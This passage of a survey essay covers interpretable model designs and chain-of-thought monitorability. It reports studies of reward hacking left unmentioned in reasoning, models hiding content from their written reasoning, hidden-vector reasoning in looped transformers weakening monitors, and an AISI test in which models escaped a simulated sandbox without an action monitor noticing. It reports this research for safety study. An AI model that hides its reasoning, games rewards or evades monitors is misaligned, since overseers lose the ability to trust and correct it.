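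The company's own experiments suggest that the pressure towards leakage is real. Early in training, Guide Labs feeds the output layer the correct labels instead of the model's own activations, then gradually uses them less. In one experiment with a smaller model, the match between concepts and names scored around 2.6 out of 5 when the labels were phased out completely, and about 3.7 when they were still used half the time. Training to predict text was evidently not enough on its own to keep the concepts close to their names. In the final model, however, the score stayed at about 3.7 when Guide Labs phased out the labels in the second stage.

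A stronger version of the objection concerns the 32 layers before the concept module. In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. The concepts that contribute most include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These accurately describe the topic, but a model recommending the opposite would probably use them too. They don't explain how the model weighed the risk or why it recommended caution.

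Guide Labs accepts this limit. It says it guarantees answers to specific questions about an output, but does not claim that people can understand the entire model. The release post describes tracing text to the training data that led to it, but the later technical report says the method only finds training passages that the model represents similarly, which may not have caused the output.

### Sparse connections

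OpenAI researchers tried to make the earlier calculation readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary transformer, each unit takes input from many others and is involved in many unrelated tasks. Their training method forces most of the weights to zero, so a person has only a few connections to follow for each unit.

Suppose a model must close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Researchers can remove parts of the network until only those needed for this task remain. The remaining parts are called a circuit, which ideally shows where the model detects the opening mark, how it carries that information forward and how it chooses the closing mark.

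Across OpenAI's test tasks, the circuits in sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When the researchers deleted each circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The tasks were simple, though, and circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately need more connections.

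The method doesn't label the units, so a person still has to work out what each one does. Gao and colleagues caution that sparsity doesn't guarantee clear meanings, because a unit with few connections can still mix several features.

Sparse models also use compute inefficiently. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply full grids of numbers, and they save little time when the zeros are scattered. Comparing models with similar loss ignores the extra compute that a sparse model may need to reach that loss. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI report a trade-off between capability and interpretability and say that their method is hard to scale.

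Researchers might get around this drawback by using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. OpenAI trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with simple linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their internal states. The training favors accurate text prediction even when some layers come from one model and some from the other. If the translation is good enough, a circuit in the sparse model might help explain the dense one. That would be a post hoc explanation, though, so researchers would have to test its faithfulness.

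*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights. In a dense model, one weight can do different jobs in different circuits, so it rarely has a single explanation. The study examined OpenAI's sparse model for computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. In the sparse models, the weights set to zero need no explanation, and people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in the dense models.

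### Prototypes in place of attention

The Prototype Transformer, a 2026 design, changes a different part of the network: self-attention, which compares every token with every other. It replaces these comparisons with a set of learned vectors, each of which gathers information from the text over a different span. As a result, doubling the length of a text doubles the computation instead of roughly quadrupling it.

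During training, some of these prototypes come to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman", and editing a prototype can change the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Unlike the prototypes in ProtoX, they aren't tied to recorded examples, so someone has to work out what each one represents after training. The model performs well on text generation and on GLUE, an older set of language tests that includes judging whether a review is positive. GLUE is a weak guide to how the design would perform in frontier models, which have to reason and write at length.

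The design has a practical advantage that most readable agents lacked. It costs less to run on long texts, so developers could adopt it even if they had no interest in its prototypes.

### Scale, replication and use

The new designs differ from the earlier agents mainly in the scale of the experiments.

| Design | Scale of the tests | Work by outsiders | Connection to a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
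| DeepMind's attention agent | 57 Atari games, one main network size | A rebuild without reported scores | Built at DeepMind |
| Steerling-8B | 10 million to 8 billion weights | An engineer ran the released model | None known |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Simple tasks in research models | Analysis of individual weights | Built at OpenAI |
| Prototype Transformer | Text generation and GLUE | None known | None known |

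Guide Labs trained models with and without its module at several sizes and budgets, which the designers of attention agents had not done. There is still little independent evidence. In Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an engineer describes running Steerling-8B on a desktop machine, which confirms that outsiders can use the model but not that its training method works as reported. Repeating the main training run would take about 161,000 GPU hours.

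No frontier laboratory is known to have based a leading model on any of these designs. OpenAI has worked on weight-sparse transformers, but that doesn't mean it uses them in its products. Similarly, DeepMind did not carry its attention agent's bottleneck over to Gato. Guide Labs was still developing its own design in October 2026, when it published a post on running interpretable diffusion models.

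Because Steerling-8B's weights are public, outsiders could test how much its predictions depend on the named concepts without retraining it. They could remove the contributions of all the named concepts, leave the unknown concepts and the residual unchanged, and measure how much worse the model became at predicting new text. If it barely got worse, most of the useful information would be in the unnamed parts.

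## Readable reasoning in frontier models

Frontier language models already have a readable part, although developers didn't add it for transparency. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps in ordinary language before it answers. People first got models to do this by asking them to "think step by step", and developers later trained them to do it routinely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this training effectively searches for the written reasoning that most helps a model reach a highly rewarded answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recalls that a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results in mid-2023.

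Steerling-8B and weight-sparse transformers were designed first to be readable and then to preserve performance. Chain of thought, like attention in game-playing agents, spread because it improved performance, and its readability was a by-product.

### Twelve steps of arithmetic

Suppose a model starts with 7 and applies a rule twelve times: halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one. The results are 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5 and 16. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the model can't do them all at once.

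A transformer runs through a fixed stack of layers for every token it writes. Each layer can use only what lower layers have produced, including their results for earlier tokens. A result can therefore return to the bottom of the stack only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. If the layers can do at most four dependent steps per pass, the model has to write down its intermediate results to solve a problem that needs more.

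| Dependent steps the layers can do per pass | Numbers the model has to write |
|---|---|
| 4 | 17, 40, 16 |
| 8 | 40, 16 |
| 12 | 16 |

In the first row, the calculation has to pass through the text, and a person can test this by editing the text. If they change 17 to 18, the model should write 7 next and then answer 17. If it still answers 16, the calculation did not depend on the written number.

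This bottleneck is looser than the one in DeepMind's attention agent, because the model can still consult the whole prompt at every step and can do any calculation short enough for its layers without writing it out. The model may also know a shortcut or remember the answer. Even during a long task, a decision that matters for safety, such as whether to rely on a suspicious hint, may take so few steps that the model doesn't need to write them out.

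*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) treats a model's need for written reasoning as a matter of degree. It also distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave a particular answer. A model might have to write out every line of a proof and still not mention that it took the target result from a user's guess.

### What a monitor gains from the text

In December 2025, OpenAI tested how well a monitor, usually another language model, could predict facts about a model's behaviour. The 13 evaluations covered 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than those that read only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally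 easier to monitor. But monitors did very poorly on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

The researchers also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range. A smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the smaller model's slightly lower capability and greater computing per answer a "monitorability tax". The comparison directly measures the performance lost by choosing the more monitorable model, but only roughly, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

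### The 2025 position paper and what followed

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from competing laboratories argue that this readability is useful but may be fragile. They accept that monitors will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. They also ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) takes up their view that developers have this tool through good luck.

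One precaution is to avoid rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning during training, since grading it may teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. The safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports this effect in a small experimental run where the grader could see the reasoning. The run measured how often the model's reasoning failed to mention reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. The share of hacks left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

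OpenAI accidentally broke this precaution in some of its training runs. After investigating, it concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small, and it built a system to prevent a repeat. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about the incident. OpenAI has also published many of its monitorability tests and the code for scoring them. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) announced the release in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which calls monitorability an important part of the company's safety strategy.

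The 2025 paper also asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Such reports matter because outsiders often can't read the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI gave customers only summaries, and that several of Anthropic's newer models left the reasoning out by default.

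### Better prediction and less need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examined two properties that should make a model harder to monitor. The first is how well it can reason without writing anything down. The second, controllability, is how well it can follow instructions about what its written reasoning should contain.

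The study, published in November, found that models get better at reasoning without writing as their pretraining improves. It measures pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability. The researchers describe controllability and the ability to reason without writing as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

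This is less reassuring than what OpenAI reported in March 2026, which was that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and that controllability fell quickly with more training after pretraining. The results may differ because the models or training methods were different, but the earlier one is no longer a reliable reason to expect the problem to shrink.

If unwritten reasoning improves as perplexity falls, it could now be improving quickly. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. With natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the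 correct next token was rising by 2% a year and is now rising by 17%.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all frontier laboratories to publish both measures. A correlation across models doesn't show how much unwritten reasoning any particular improvement will bring, and better prediction of code may not help equally with other subjects. Still, the trend is awkward for anyone who hopes to preserve readable reasoning, because lower perplexity is what developers are trying to achieve in pretraining.

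### Forty minutes of mathematics without working

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It summarises a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

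*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports the results of a test in which AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. These figures are estimates of difficulty, and they would be too high if the model had met similar problems in training.

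AISI also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

A separate experiment used a monitor that had access to a model's actions but not its reasoning. AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, code-named DERWENT. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. The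 monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The monitor in the sandbox test had no access to the models' reasoning, so the result doesn't measure how readable that reasoning is. The result still matters because monitoring actions is one alternative if written reasoning becomes less informative, and it seems to be getting less effective too. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI's researchers see no sign of the trends reversing on their own.

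### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some designs let a model do more of its reasoning in hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, instead of in words. One attraction is that a vector can hold much more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a hidden vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536. A model can use only part of that room, but writing a single token still discards most of what the vector contained.

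A looped transformer is one such design. It sends its hidden vectors through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Applying a stack of L layers T times gives an effective depth of L × T without adding weights. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally loops four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers per token. In the arithmetic example, a second pass would let the model do eight steps before writing, and the 17 would no longer appear in the text.

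GPT-6 Astra may work in a similar way. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that it uses "recurrent depth". If so, looping may explain some of its jump from six minutes to 40, but its better pretraining may also explain the jump, and we can't tell from the AISI figures how much each contributed.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) reports a more controlled test that changed only the number of loops in Ouro. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as a user's guess. A monitor then judged whether the written reasoning disclosed the model's use of that guess.

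Their score adjusts for questions that the model could have answered without the guess. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without the guess and 80% of the time with it. Then at least half of its successes with the guess are due to the guess. If the monitor flags 30% of all successes with the guess, the score is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. The maximum score is 100%.

The table gives scores for the smaller Ouro model when the prompt told it not to mention the guess.

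| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores for written reasoning on the other five tasks changed little. Accuracy also stayed about the same on most tasks, with occasional small gains. For example, the larger Ouro model did slightly better on science with eight loops than with four. In these tests, extra hidden computation made some reasoning less readable without improving accuracy much. But four loops is Ouro's default, and a model trained to use eight might gain more.

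Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable. That comparison is noisier, because the models had different training data and methods. All the models were small, so the results are weak evidence about a system such as Astra.

### When the text stops paying for itself

Written reasoning should last longest on tasks that require far more dependent steps than a model's layers can handle. Frontier agents now work on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning still needs notes for those. A design that can pass hidden vectors from one step to the next indefinitely might not need them. Developers would then be keeping the text mainly for safety, as the designers of readable game-playing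 agents had hoped engineers would do.

Training might make a model's written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy a particular monitor. The researchers deliberately made the reasoning of three kinds of model less informative, and the method improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. But the method doesn't force a model to do its reasoning in the text, so a capable model could still do much of it in its layers.

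The other option is to accept the monitorability tax, which OpenAI said in 2025 might become necessary for high-stakes uses. In its experiment, OpenAI found a small loss of capability in mathematics, science and coding, but it did not test designs that reason in hidden vectors. If those designs improve, a developer that insists on written reasoning will give up more capability each year. It will also be competing with developers that don't insist on it, and Constantin reports that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability for this reason.
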